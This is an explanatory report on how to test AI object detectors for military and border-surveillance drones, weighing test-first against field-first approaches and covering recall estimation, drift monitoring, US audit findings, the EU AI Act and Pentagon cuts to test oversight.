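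Quantization can make a detector more sensitive to distribution shift. In a common method, the developer runs sample images through the model, notes the range of values inside it and divides that range into 256 steps. If the sample contains only summer images and their values run from 0 to 10, the quantized model will record a value of 14, caused by glare from snow, as 10. The original model would have kept the 14. Developers should therefore include winter images in the sample, and testers should compare the quantized and original models in every condition, because a summer test might show no difference.

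### Whether larger general-purpose models remove the problem

Project Maven's models failed in snow because they had learned mostly from desert images. General-purpose vision models learn from far larger and more varied image collections, which probably include snow, jungle and farm trucks. Some of these models also accept instructions in words, so an operator could change what the system looks for without retraining it. That would help with some changes in what a label means, but not with detecting troops hidden under a tarpaulin.

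*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, finds that the larger general-purpose models can make complex decisions in context but have not yet been shown to perform reliably in variable conditions. They are also too slow for many drone tasks and too large for small drones. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Until then, most drones can use such models only over a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

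These limits are less serious for the border drone than for an attack drone. The border drone has a ground station, nobody is shooting at it, and an alert that arrives five seconds late is still useful. GovAI expects armed forces to field less robust systems first in lower-risk roles, including non-lethal ones. The force could therefore run a large model on the ground as a second check on the drone's alerts. But that model would need the full video to find people the small detector had missed, and the drone may have to compress the video to send it over the link.

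Larger models still have trouble with distance and angle. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), which combines results from a decade of research on aerial images, concludes that accuracy depends on altitude, view, object size and time horizon, and that scaling up models helps little. In *TDBench* (2025), researchers placed simulated cameras at heights from 5 to 150 metres above the same scenes and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether certain objects were present. Accuracy generally fell with height. It peaked at 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 metres for cars and 15 metres for trucks and buses.

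Results like these soon become outdated, because the models in a published study are often a generation or more behind current ones. Some of the difficulty will remain, though. When the operator zooms out, the walker covers about 2 pixels by 6, and no model can recover details the camera didn't record, although a better model might get more information from the walker's movement and surroundings. General-purpose models will therefore probably help most with unfamiliar backgrounds and least with targets that are too small. They still need testing in snow, since their developers rarely disclose what data they were trained on.

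### Why a high test score doesn't guarantee good field performance

People usually trust a detector based on its test results, assuming that the test images are a fair sample of what the drone will see on its mission. If they are, a detector that found 82 percent of the targets in the test images will find about 82 percent on the mission. In the desert example, the detector did find 82 percent in testing, but the test images were not a fair sample of what the drone would see on its mission.

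A larger test set does not make the second premise true. With 100,000 vehicles, most of them in desert, testers could measure the test recall of 0.82 almost exactly, but recall on the snowy mission would still be 0.43. Drawing the test images at random does not help either, because it makes them representative only of the collection they came from.

A field demonstration also shows only how a model performs in the conditions of the demonstration, such as a clear day in July. The Pentagon rates a technology's readiness from 1 to 9, where level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that a model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

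A good test score is still some evidence. The road-debris systems ranked in the same order when the images changed, so a test can help a buyer choose between detectors even when its scores don't match those in live use. This doesn't always work, as with the two detectors that tied at 0.82.

Testers can avoid relying on the weak premise by reporting recall for each condition. The force can then calculate the average for any mix of those conditions, or plan around the lowest figure, 0.30 in the example, if it can't predict the mix. Both figures hold only while the images within each condition look much as they did in the test and the labels keep their meaning, but this is easier to check than the weak premise. Neither this method nor theory can give a figure for untested conditions. According to the National Academies, many AI models behave in ways that researchers do not yet understand well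 when noise or faulty equipment corrupts their data.

The figures also stop being valid when the developer retrains the model. Training on winter images might raise recall in snow from 0.30 to 0.80 while lowering it in desert from 0.95 to 0.85. The National Academies therefore call for regression testing after retraining, which means repeating earlier tests, including the desert tests in this example, to check that nothing has got worse.

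## Testing a drone that watches a border

An army might offer a border force a detector that it has tested in snow and desert, and again after every retraining. The model would be well tested, but nobody would have validated it for the border force's mission, which differs from the army's in more than environment.

| | Battlefield | Border |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in view | Often soldiers, near a front | Mostly civilians, such as farmers and hikers |
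| Targets | Can be common | Perhaps ten a night along 50 km |
| Length of the watch | Weeks or months | Years, over the same valleys |
| After an alert | A closer look or a strike | A stop, a rescue or a military response |

Some of the army's results would still be useful. If it found that the system detects 85 percent of people walking on snow at night, the border force can start from that figure, provided the camera, range and snow are similar. The army's precision figure won't apply at the border, because targets are rarer there and a correct alert means something different. Suppose 200 people walk near the line on a summer day and 10 of them cross illegally. A detector that flagged all 200 and nothing else would have perfect precision for people, but if a patrol answered every alert, 95 percent of the people it stopped would not have crossed illegally.

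A long watch also gives smugglers time to adapt. In Axios' *Trump's border blind spot* (2026), Captain Timothy Williams, who runs a camera programme for the sheriff of Cochise County, Arizona, describes groups crossing difficult terrain in head-to-toe camouflage. As more crossers wear camouflage, the drone's recall falls. Guards would get fewer alerts and might conclude that fewer people were crossing.

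The pass mark also depends on how the force responds to an alert. Someone with hypothermia may be lying still, which can make them much harder to detect. A rescue service would accept many false alerts to find that person. On a disputed border, where a patrol might run into foreign soldiers, commanders might accept very few. The force should set a separate requirement for each kind of response.

### Presence, identity and intent

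Testers can establish whether a person was present, because a walker's satellite tracker records whether they were in the gully. Identity is also a matter of fact, but a figure 9 pixels wide doesn't reveal it, so someone usually has to stop the person and ask. Intent is much harder to test. If a force wanted software that flags "suspicious" behaviour, such as waiting behind a wall, its testers would need to know which people meant to smuggle something.

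None of the obvious substitutes for knowing a person's intent is good enough. If analysts label old footage as suspicious or innocent, the test measures only how often the software agrees with them. Tests with actors playing smugglers measure how well it recognises acted smuggling. Testers could instead record what each person did next, which is real ground truth for a prediction about behaviour. But if a patrol stops someone 500 metres short of the border, the record won't show whether that person would have crossed.

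Searches provide some evidence, but only about the people searched. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 people, guards search all 100, and 20 are carrying drugs. Precision is 20 percent, but recall is unknown because nobody searched the other 900. If guards also searched a random 100 of those 900 and found 5 carriers, they could estimate 45 carriers among the 900, which would put recall at 20 / 65, or 31 percent. However, searching people the software did not flag may be illegal.

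Even experienced officers' decisions are hard to score. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, relays a statement that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can't classify an individual secondary examination of a traveller as effective or ineffective. Officers order these examinations for many reasons, and an examination that finds no violation may still have been worthwhile. CBP's programme for checking how well its inspections work at official crossings uses too small a sample to estimate unlawful entries there, and officials told GAO that the programme would not run in fiscal 2026.

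It would be more sensible to have the drone report what it can observe, such as "three people, stationary for 20 minutes, 400 metres from the line", and leave the guard to interpret it. Testers can check every part of that message.

### Why patrol records can't show recall

Patrol records show how many crossings the force detected but not how many there were, and testers need both numbers to calculate recall. The US Border Patrol counts the people it arrests and the "got aways", people who escaped into the country but whom agents saw crossing or whose footprints they found. Axios reports about 70,000 got aways for fiscal 2025. Neither count includes people who crossed unseen and left no trace.

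Arrest figures are ambiguous. According to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), the number of people caught near the Canadian border more than tripled between fiscal 2019 and 2024, while CBP was adding surveillance technology. More people may have crossed, or agents may have spotted a larger share of them. On the Mexican border, arrests in January 2026 were 79 percent lower than a year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Trump's record border numbers are hiding* (2026), an opinion article. A fall that large almost certainly means fewer people tried to cross, but it doesn't show what share got through. RAND's *Measuring Illegal Border Crossing Between Ports of Entry* (2011) called such counts unreliable management tools.

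Adding cameras doesn't by itself show how many people cross undetected. The Cochise County programme tracks 200 to 300 crossers a month, and agents catch about 33 percent of them, but that arrest rate covers only people the cameras recorded.

Analysts can estimate unseen crossings from repeat arrests. As Whitley explains in *Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events*, many people whom agents catch and return to Mexico soon try again. If everyone keeps trying until they succeed, and every attempt carries the same risk of capture, then the share of returned people who are caught again equals that risk. If agents catch 40 percent of them again, 1,000 arrests imply 2,500 attempts and 1,500 successful entries. But if a fifth of those returned give up, agents are catching 40 of every 80 people who try again, so the risk is 50 percent and the estimated number of successful entries falls to 1,000.

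The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a model that depends on this kind of assumption. It relies on a second model, built in 2016, to estimate how many people give up, and GAO found that officials still had not assessed whether the second model's inputs predict well. That estimate draws on a survey of migrants' intentions, which did not take place in 2021 or 2022. CBP has developed an alternative simulator that combines sensor data with assumptions about how migrants and patrols respond to each other. DHS statisticians thought the simulator's count of got aways was too high, but they did not write an evaluation. GAO notes that nobody can fully validate the estimates of undetected entries from the DHS model or the CBP simulator against observed data.

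### Sending test walkers

The most direct remedy is to stage crossings that the testers know about. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes recruiting people to attempt a crossing to estimate the chance of arrest. Ecologists call the same method plant-capture, because they release marked animals and count how many they trap.

Suppose 60 test walkers cross at times the guards don't know, and the drone flags 48. Its estimated recall is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 88 percent. If it flagged 120 real crossings over the same period, the estimated number of real crossings is 120 / 0.8, or 150. With the uncertainty about recall alone, that total could range from about 136 to 176.

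This works only if the walkers are as hard to find as the people they represent. Staff in ordinary jackets who follow a footpath will make the drone look better than it is. If its recall for camouflaged smugglers is really 50 percent, the 120 flagged crossings mean there were 240 crossings in total, not 150. Testers could ask experienced guards to choose the routes and clothing, and copy the methods of people whom patrols have caught. But those methods failed, so even a careful copy may be too easy to detect.

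Safety also limits where walkers can go. They could be shot on a militarised border, which would be a good reason to hold the trial on similar ground farther back. How well the result applied to the border would then depend on how similar the ground was.

### Comparing the drone with another sensor

The other remedy uses real crossings and needs a second sensor, such as a line of devices that detect footsteps through the ground. Suppose the drone flags 60 crossings in a month, the ground sensors flag 50, and 30 appear in both records. The drone found 30 of the ground sensors' 50, so its estimated recall is 0.6. If it also found 60 percent of all crossings, the total is 60 / 0.6, or 100. In general, the estimated total is

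*N* = *D* × *G* / *B*,

where *D* is the drone's count, *G* is the ground sensors' count and *B* is the number in both. The same arithmetic gave the number of people that two labellers had both missed. With only 50 crossings to check against, the drone's recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent.

The formula assumes that a crossing missed by one sensor is no harder than average for the other to detect. In practice, both may miss crossings in the same places. In another 100 crossings, the drone again flags 60 and the ground sensors flag 50.

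| Route | Real crossings | Drone | Ground sensors | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open slope | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Wooded gully | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 39 |

The drone's true recall is still 0.6, but the testers calculate 39 / 50, or 0.78, and estimate only 77 crossings. The drone looks better than it is because the crossings available for checking are mostly the easy ones. Separate calculations for each route correct this here, giving a recall of 0.9 on the slope and 0.3 in the gully, with 50 crossings on each. This works less well with real data, because an estimate based on three shared detections is very uncertain and the testers may not know what makes a crossing hard. If another 50 people used a ravine that neither sensor covered, the records would be the same, but true recall would be 0.4.

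Other errors make the drone look worse than it is. Animals and weather also set off ground sensors. If 10 of the original 50 detections were deer, the drone was right to ignore them, and its recall was 30 / 40, or 0.75. Testers can also fail to match the drone's alerts to ground sensor detections of the same crossings. If they miss five matches, they will calculate a recall of 25 / 50, or 0.5.

The ground sensors also have to work separately from the drone. If a ground alarm prompts the operator to turn the drone's camera toward the spot, the drone will "find" nearly everything the ground sensors found. Cochise County's cameras could provide a comparison for a federal drone, but the county shares its data with the Border Patrol, so testers would have to count only the crossings the drone flagged before anyone passed on the county's alert. Ground cameras may also miss the same camouflaged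 people as the drone's camera, so footstep sensors would probably be better.

The force can combine both remedies by sending walkers through the gullies and ravines where it suspects that all its sensors are weak.

### What auditors found at American borders

American auditors have repeatedly found that CBP lacked the measurements to show whether its surveillance worked. The most detailed example is the DHS inspector general's 2014 audit, *Unmanned Aircraft System Program*. CBP's ten Predator B drones carried video cameras, and two could carry a radar called VADER that detected people and vehicles. When the radar picked something up, an operator confirmed it on video, much as a guard checks the invented drone's alerts.

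After eight years, the drone programme at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had no verifiable performance measures. CBP had planned 23,296 flight hours for fiscal 2013, but the drones flew 5,102, mainly because of tight budgets. Auditors put the cost at $12,255 an hour. CBP's figure was $2,468, which left out pilots and overhead. CBP credited the drones with 2,161 of 120,939 arrests in the Tucson sector, or 1.8 percent, and 111 of 154,453 in the Rio Grande Valley, or less than 0.1 percent.

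Those percentages don't measure recall either, because a drone might have detected many people whom no patrol could reach, and the aircraft concentrated on about 170 miles of a border nearly 2,000 miles long. They are still poor results for a programme that expected to increase arrests. Agents in Arizona also told the auditors that ground equipment would probably have detected the same people. A test should therefore measure what the drone adds. In the first example above, the ground sensors found 50 crossings by themselves and the drone added 30.

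CBP kept the radar mostly around one Border Patrol station, where a detection was more likely to end in an arrest. This was a reasonable use of a scarce sensor, but it left analysts without data on other stretches of the border, where they had hoped to find gaps in surveillance.

Auditors had similar complaints about ground equipment. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2017) reports that CBP needed better data to measure what its camera towers and truck-mounted radars contributed. TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures* puts US spending on towers at nearly $6 billion over two decades and describes the lack of meaningful performance measures as a recurring problem. By contrast, HigherGov's *CBP*, a page on the current tower programme, cites a cost-benefit analysis that found a return of 1,092 percent. The benefits in that calculation seem hard to check without knowing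 how many more people the towers detect.

Testing of the newest towers may be better, since FedScoop reports that outside validators and border agents take part. But more towers need more people to watch them, and GAO reports that CBP has had trouble filling those jobs on the Canadian border. A trial with a full team of operators would overstate what an understaffed station can do.

### Evidence from India

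India has to police its borders and also faces a risk of war there. Palit (2024), in *AI and India*, makes the security case for AI there by citing illegal migration from Bangladesh and Myanmar, terrorism from Pakistan and China's military build-up in Ladakh. A detector that finds vehicles massing on a plateau may miss two people wading across a river at night, so an Indian programme would need separate tests for each kind of target.

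Little public evidence shows how well India's systems perform. *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* (Sareen, 2025) credits AI with a pivotal part in India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, including in surveillance, but notes that few published studies assess operational performance. Success in a campaign doesn't measure recall, because the winning side may still have missed many targets.

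Bishnoi and Bakshi (2026), in *Emerging Threat Vectors*, warn that Western experience with drones has limited relevance to India because Western forces mostly used them against distant armed groups, whereas India faces two capable armies across disputed borders. They recommend starting with supervised surveillance before moving to more complex uses. They also write that India lacks its own certification mechanisms for drones, so a foreign supplier's test report may be a buyer's main evidence.

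### Which law applies

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. The exemption depends on how a drone is used, regardless of who owns it. An army drone that only watches for an invasion is exempt, but the Act applies if the army lends it to the border police to find migrants. A government could argue that all border surveillance protects national security, but Verfassungsblog notes that the EU's top court reads such exceptions strictly, and the word "exclusively" makes it hard to exempt a drone used for both defence and policing.

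Under the Act, the border drone would be "high-risk", a category with extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this classification depends on the system's intended purpose, not on the location or type of sensor. The Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives the example of unmanned platforms that detect people approaching a border and trigger patrols. A system used only to find people in distress at sea and coordinate their rescue is not high-risk under these rules, even if it runs the same detector. The exemption for minor, preparatory tasks would not cover the border drone, because its alerts trigger patrols.

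Article 10 of the Act requires test data to reflect the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, so a supplier would struggle to justify testing a border drone only on combat footage. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare. Like the American defence manual, the Act sets no minimum recall.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the date for border systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. That deadline matters mainly for systems already in service. Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards they could use to show compliance. By October 2026 the standards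 bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament has since updated.

American practice relies more on reporting results. Customs and Border Protection is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the Pentagon's test manual doesn't bind it. A 2017 defence act requires the department to publish 43 measures of border security each year. The department's latest report contained 40 of them, 19 of which differed from the definitions in the law. One of the missing measures was how much each Border Patrol sector knows about current illegal crossings, which is close to what a surveillance drone is meant to find out.

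The main civilian law Palit identifies in India is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which covers personal data, not detection rates. The government was still drafting rules for AI in March 2024. The defence ministry's ETAI principles cover reliability but leave each programme to set its own figures.

### What testing can settle about wider use

Supporters of wider use argue that AI lets a small force watch a long border and keeps agents out of danger. To test part of this claim, a force could randomly choose which nights guards work with the drone's alerts and which nights they work without them, and send 100 walkers across under each arrangement. If the guards caught 70 with alerts and 45 without, at the same staffing, the system would be helping them find people. It is harder to establish whether the system also deters crossings, because fewer alerts could mean either that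 fewer people are crossing or that they are hiding better.

Rights groups object to errors, discrimination and the surveillance itself. Statewatch, which opposes the security exemptions in the AI Act, warns of exclusion and discrimination and lists possible future uses such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. Testers can check whether the detector makes more errors for some people than for others. A walker 9 pixels wide has no visible facial features, but the detector might respond to loose clothing or the size of a group. If its alerts led patrols to stop lawful walkers from one village three times as often as those from another, the force could find that in its records, provided it logged every stop and its outcome. Testers should also measure recall for children, who could be harder to find in a rescue because they are smaller.

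Testers can also check how well the drone's data is protected. A later audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that US Customs and Border Protection had not effectively safeguarded images and video from its drones, and had no privacy assessment to show which data needed protection. A security team can try to break into the stored video, and auditors can check whether the border force deletes footage of farmers when it says it will.

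The objection to watching everyone who lives near a border applies however accurate the detector is. It would be stronger against a detector with perfect recall, which would record every farmer on every trip to the fields.

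## Whether to field first and test in use

Testing the invented drone properly would take about a year, because some of the 348 crossings need snow and the testers will lose many flights to bad weather and breakdowns. Meanwhile, people will keep crossing the border every night. The force could instead put the drone into service now and finish testing it in use.

### The case for early fielding

Supporters of early fielding argue first that waiting does harm. Suppose ten people cross each night, and guards watching raw video find 70 percent of them, while the drone would find 85 percent. During a year of testing, the guards would miss about 550 more people than the drone would have.

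Supporters add that conditions change faster than test cycles. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports an expected average of about 12 years for 79 major American weapon programmes to deliver a first capability. An enemy will have changed its methods several times by then. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

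They also argue that use yields the best data, because no test range can reproduce the sheep, weather and smugglers that the force itself encounters. Hegseth wants operators to get AI early and give feedback "within days not years". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, partly agrees. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office plans to use data from early versions in operation, and to work with industry to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner.

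The case for fielding first is stronger for a surveillance drone than for a weapon, since a drone that only watches does little harm when it is wrong. A guard checks each alert, and if the drone misses someone, the guards might have missed that person without it too. Supporters also expect users to notice faults and engineers to fix them, perhaps overnight, because replacing a detector is much easier than replacing a wing.

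### When conditions change faster than the tests

The 12-year average covers the Pentagon's largest programmes, whereas the border drone needs one winter. GAO also doubts that testing causes most of the delay. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" for plans that were unrealistic from the start, though programmes often blame their delays on problems found in tests.

Rapid change also weakens the evidence from use. If smugglers change their clothing every month, last month's alerts are as out of date as last month's test. Supporters of fielding first can reply that use continues after a test campaign ends, but this is an advantage only if someone keeps checking what the drone misses.

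The harm from waiting also depends on whether the drone performs as promised. If it finds 85 percent of people in the eight months without snow but only 45 percent in the other four, it would find about 365 more people than the guards in the snow-free months and about 305 fewer in the snow, a net gain of only 60. If the force used the drone only in conditions where it had already passed testing, it would find all 365 additional people and could use the winter to test the drone in snow. The harm from waiting is therefore a good reason to field the drone in tested conditions but a poor reason to field it everywhere.

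### What the drone's own records leave out

Using a drone in service reveals things that test planners overlook, but a force can get some of this benefit before fielding. In an operational test of the Blackjack, having real ground units give the orders showed testers how often the fuselage blocked the camera.

Footage from service is less useful for finding missed people, because guards mostly check alerts. Suppose ten people cross each night. Seven use an open slope, where the drone detects them all, and three use a gully, where it misses them all. After 100 nights, the company has 700 new labelled examples from the slope and none from the gully. Retraining on these would mainly improve the detector where it already works.

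Rare conditions also take a long time to accumulate in ordinary use. If the border averages ten crossings a night and one in 200 involves someone crawling over snow at night, it would take 580 nights to record 29 such crossings. Testers could stage that many in a few weeks of winter.

Supporters can answer that someone could review footage that produced no alert. This would help, but it takes a lot of work. A reviewer might watch 60 one-minute clips chosen at random from a ten-hour night. If a person the AI missed was in view for two minutes, the chance that at least one clip shows them is roughly one in four, and the reviewer might still not notice them.

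### How a drone that only watches can do harm

Whether an alert does harm depends on how people respond to it. A false alert can lead a patrol to stop a farmer, and in the Barisha raid an attack followed the detection of a vehicle.

Missed people become a bigger problem if the force gives up the method the drone was meant to replace. If it reassigns the guards who watched raw video and the drone's recall then falls to 45 percent, the force will find fewer people than it did before it bought the drone, and nobody will be watching the video that could reveal the problem.

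A force can avoid this by keeping its old arrangements during the trial. It then has to run both, so a commander who is short of staff will want to end the overlap early. The force should set the length of the overlap by how long it takes to notice faults.

Loose standards may also spread. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for civilian systems. A border police force that bought a detector because an army already used it would also accept the army's view of how much risk is tolerable.

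### How runtime assurance works

Users notice false alarms much sooner than missed detections. Guards will complain on the first night if a detector flags every sheep, but they may not notice that it misses people in fog, because they get no alert. The force therefore needs monitoring that doesn't depend on complaints.

Runtime assurance, the monitor-and-fallback method mentioned earlier, comes from flight control. On the border drone, the detector keeps running while small conventional programs estimate visibility, image contrast, frame rate and navigation error. A decision module compares these figures with limits the testers have set and shows the guard the detector's alerts if the figures are within them. Otherwise, it shows a warning and the raw video, with a box around anything that moves.

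The module might switch to the fallback when visibility stays below 4 km for 30 seconds, and switch back only after ten minutes above that limit. Without the longer wait, the screen could keep changing as fog drifted past. Testers can check the module's rules line by line, but they still have to test whether the visibility estimate is right.

The module shouldn't rely on the detector's own scores, because the Air Force's overconfident missile detector would have passed a check based on them. A better check would use a few heated posts at known places along the border. If their contrast in the thermal image fell below a set limit, a person at the same distance would probably be hard to see too.

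Suppose one person crosses every hour for 1,000 hours, 50 of them foggy. The detector finds 90 percent of people in clear air and 20 percent in fog, while a guard using the fallback finds 70 percent in clear air and 40 percent in fog. The monitor switches to the fallback in 45 of the foggy hours and, by mistake, in 38 of the clear ones. The force would find about 865 people without the monitor and 866 with it, because switching finds about nine more people in fog but eight fewer in clear air.

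In flight control, a fallback can prevent a crash, but the border drone's fallback can't see through fog either. The main benefit here is that the guard learns in 45 of the 50 foggy hours that the drone is nearly blind, so they can send a patrol or rely on ground sensors. Runtime assurance can also help during testing, because a team with a working monitor and fallback can fly an immature system sooner.

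### Detecting drift

Drift monitoring checks for gradual changes that may have made the test results outdated. It can use the detector's inputs, its outputs or verified results.

Inputs are the quickest to check because nobody has to label them. Suppose 50 percent of the test frames were dark, 30 percent medium and 20 percent bright. In the first week of snow, the shares are 10, 20 and 70 percent. One common measure, the population stability index, is

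Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q* / *p*),

where *p* is each band's old share and *q* its new one. Here it comes to 1.31, and a rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The monitor could raise this warning on the first snowy morning. But it measures brightness, so it can't tell whether recall has fallen, and it would give no warning if smugglers simply changed their clothes.

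A sudden change in outputs, such as the number of alerts or the spread of their scores, is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself. If alerts fall from 109 a night to 60, the detector may be missing people, or the shepherds may have taken their flocks down the valley.

The force can detect a fall in recall only from verified crossings, which it knows about independently of the drone, from footstep sensors or test walkers. It has to wait for enough of these crossings to distinguish a real fall from chance.

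### How long a fall in recall goes unnoticed

Suppose recall drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The force wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false warning and an 80 percent chance of noticing the drop. The usual approximation for the number of verified crossings is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2]²,

which gives roughly 20. In practice, the force could raise a warning if the drone missed 5 or more of 20 people. An unchanged detector would do so 4 percent of the time, and the worse one 76 percent of the time. Waiting for 25 crossings and 6 misses raises the 76 percent to 81.

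If ten people cross a busy sector each night and the footstep sensors record half of them, the force gets five verified crossings a night. A quiet sector might take a month to yield that many.

| Fall in recall | Verified crossings needed | Busy sector | Quiet sector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 0.7 | about 20 | 4 nights | 4 months |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | about 70 | 14 nights | 14 months |
| 0.9 to 0.85 | about 250 | 50 nights | over 4 years |

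In either sector, 40 people cross before the 20 verified crossings are complete, so with the larger fall the drone misses about eight extra people. But in the quiet sector the fault lasts four months. If snow caused it, the snow may have melted before the force has enough evidence to act.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the drop happens just as a new count begins and that the crossings are independent. Four foggy nights in a row could produce five misses without any lasting change in the detector. The footstep sensors may also miss the same difficult crossings as the drone.

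A busy sector also gets more false warnings. Each year it completes about 91 counts of 20, so an unchanged detector would set off about four false warnings a year. The quiet sector completes three counts a year, so it would get one false warning about every eight years.

Test walkers can shorten the delay. Five walkers a night for four nights provide 20 verified crossings in any sector. If the force ran this exercise every month in the quiet sector, it would usually detect the larger fall in about a month instead of four. But it would have to stage 240 crossings a year, which is a substantial part of the testing it hoped to avoid.

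Frequent updates make the problem worse because each new version needs its own evidence. If the company updates the detector every month, the quiet sector gets only about five verified crossings per version. Without walkers, the force might never learn that one version was much worse than the last. Supporters of early fielding want fast updates and quick discovery of faults, but on a quiet border, fast updates can prevent the force from discovering faults.

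### Logs, rollback and retesting after an update

When a warning comes, engineers need records to find the cause. The drone should log the detector's version and hash, the camera settings, the weather, and every alert with the guard's response. It should also keep boxes that scored just below the threshold and some randomly chosen footage without alerts. Lowering the threshold may help if the low-scoring boxes contain many real people, but it won't help if the missed people have no boxes at all.

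Rolling back to the previous version works well after a bad update if the force has kept the old model and its threshold and tracker settings. It does not help with snow, since the old version was trained on the same summer images.

A safer way to introduce an update is to run it in shadow mode, where the new version processes live video but sends its alerts only to a log. Suppose both versions process video of the same 100 verified crossings. Both detect 80 of them, the old version alone detects another 10, and the new version alone detects another 3. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The same totals, 90 and 83, from two separate sets of 100 crossings would be weaker evidence that the new version is worse.

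Shadow mode would have been a suitable way to test the faulty Maven update that tests caught before release. If the team had fielded the update first, users would have had to discover the problem during operations.

For the border force, the retesting triggers that the American manual requires might be these.

| Event | Immediate response | Test before normal use resumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model parameters | Run the update in shadow mode | Replay recorded crossings in every condition, then stage live ones |
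| New camera or onboard computer | Keep the old equipment flying | Repeat laboratory tests and some flights |
| Snow on more than 40 percent of the ground | Warn the guard and use the fallback | Stage crossings on snow |
| Five misses in 20 verified crossings | Roll back if there was a recent update | Find the cause, then test that condition |

Replaying recorded crossings takes only hours, so the company can do it after every small change. But the force needs fresh footage from time to time, or developers will gradually fit the detector to the old recordings.

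None of this requires waiting until a system is finished. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems treats testing as a continuum and calls for continuous validation of fielded systems that keep changing. In 2023 the National Academies urged the US Air Force to test AI throughout a system's life. Both add testing in service to earlier testing, whereas the strongest form of early fielding replaces earlier testing with testing in service.

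### The American turn to speed

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In other words, the department would accept more risk when buying a system so that troops face less risk from going without it. GAO reports that a memo from the same month directs the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

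The January 2026 strategy goes further by directing the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The requirement covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so it doesn't apply to a detector built specifically for a surveillance drone. It could apply to the language model that writes the border commander's nightly summary, and the test manual doesn't yet have a procedure for testing that model. If the 30-day limit applied to the detector, testers would have to stage six crossings every night to finish the 180-crossing test in time.

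The strategy also mentions test and evaluation in an ambiguous passage on "blockers". It orders the department to eliminate blockers "to" data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring, which could mean removing whatever slows testing down. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* reports that Hegseth also spoke of barriers to testing in a speech that month. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself is one of the obstacles. Testers would get more ranges and shorter queues under the first reading, as companies did when the Army opened its test sites, but would do fewer tests under the second.

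A new Barrier Removal Board decides such cases each month and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The test manual is department policy, so the board could probably waive parts of it for a surveillance drone. Statute requires the Pentagon's test office to approve operational test plans for major programmes, but a small drone is unlikely to count as one. The strategy also requires measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not of missed targets or false alarms. A programme could therefore do well on speed and usage even if its detector missed half the people it should find.

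### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Hegseth had already shrunk the test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, limits it to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military staff and ends its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had partly prompted the decision.

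The Pentagon's testing office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a lower count of 94 total staff, including 82 civilians. The number of posts had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

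GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged with others or ended, while the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reports gaps in the office's electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge a jamming trial. When a support contract stopped, the office also had trouble getting test data for about two months.

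In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding, according to Defense News. Staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests.

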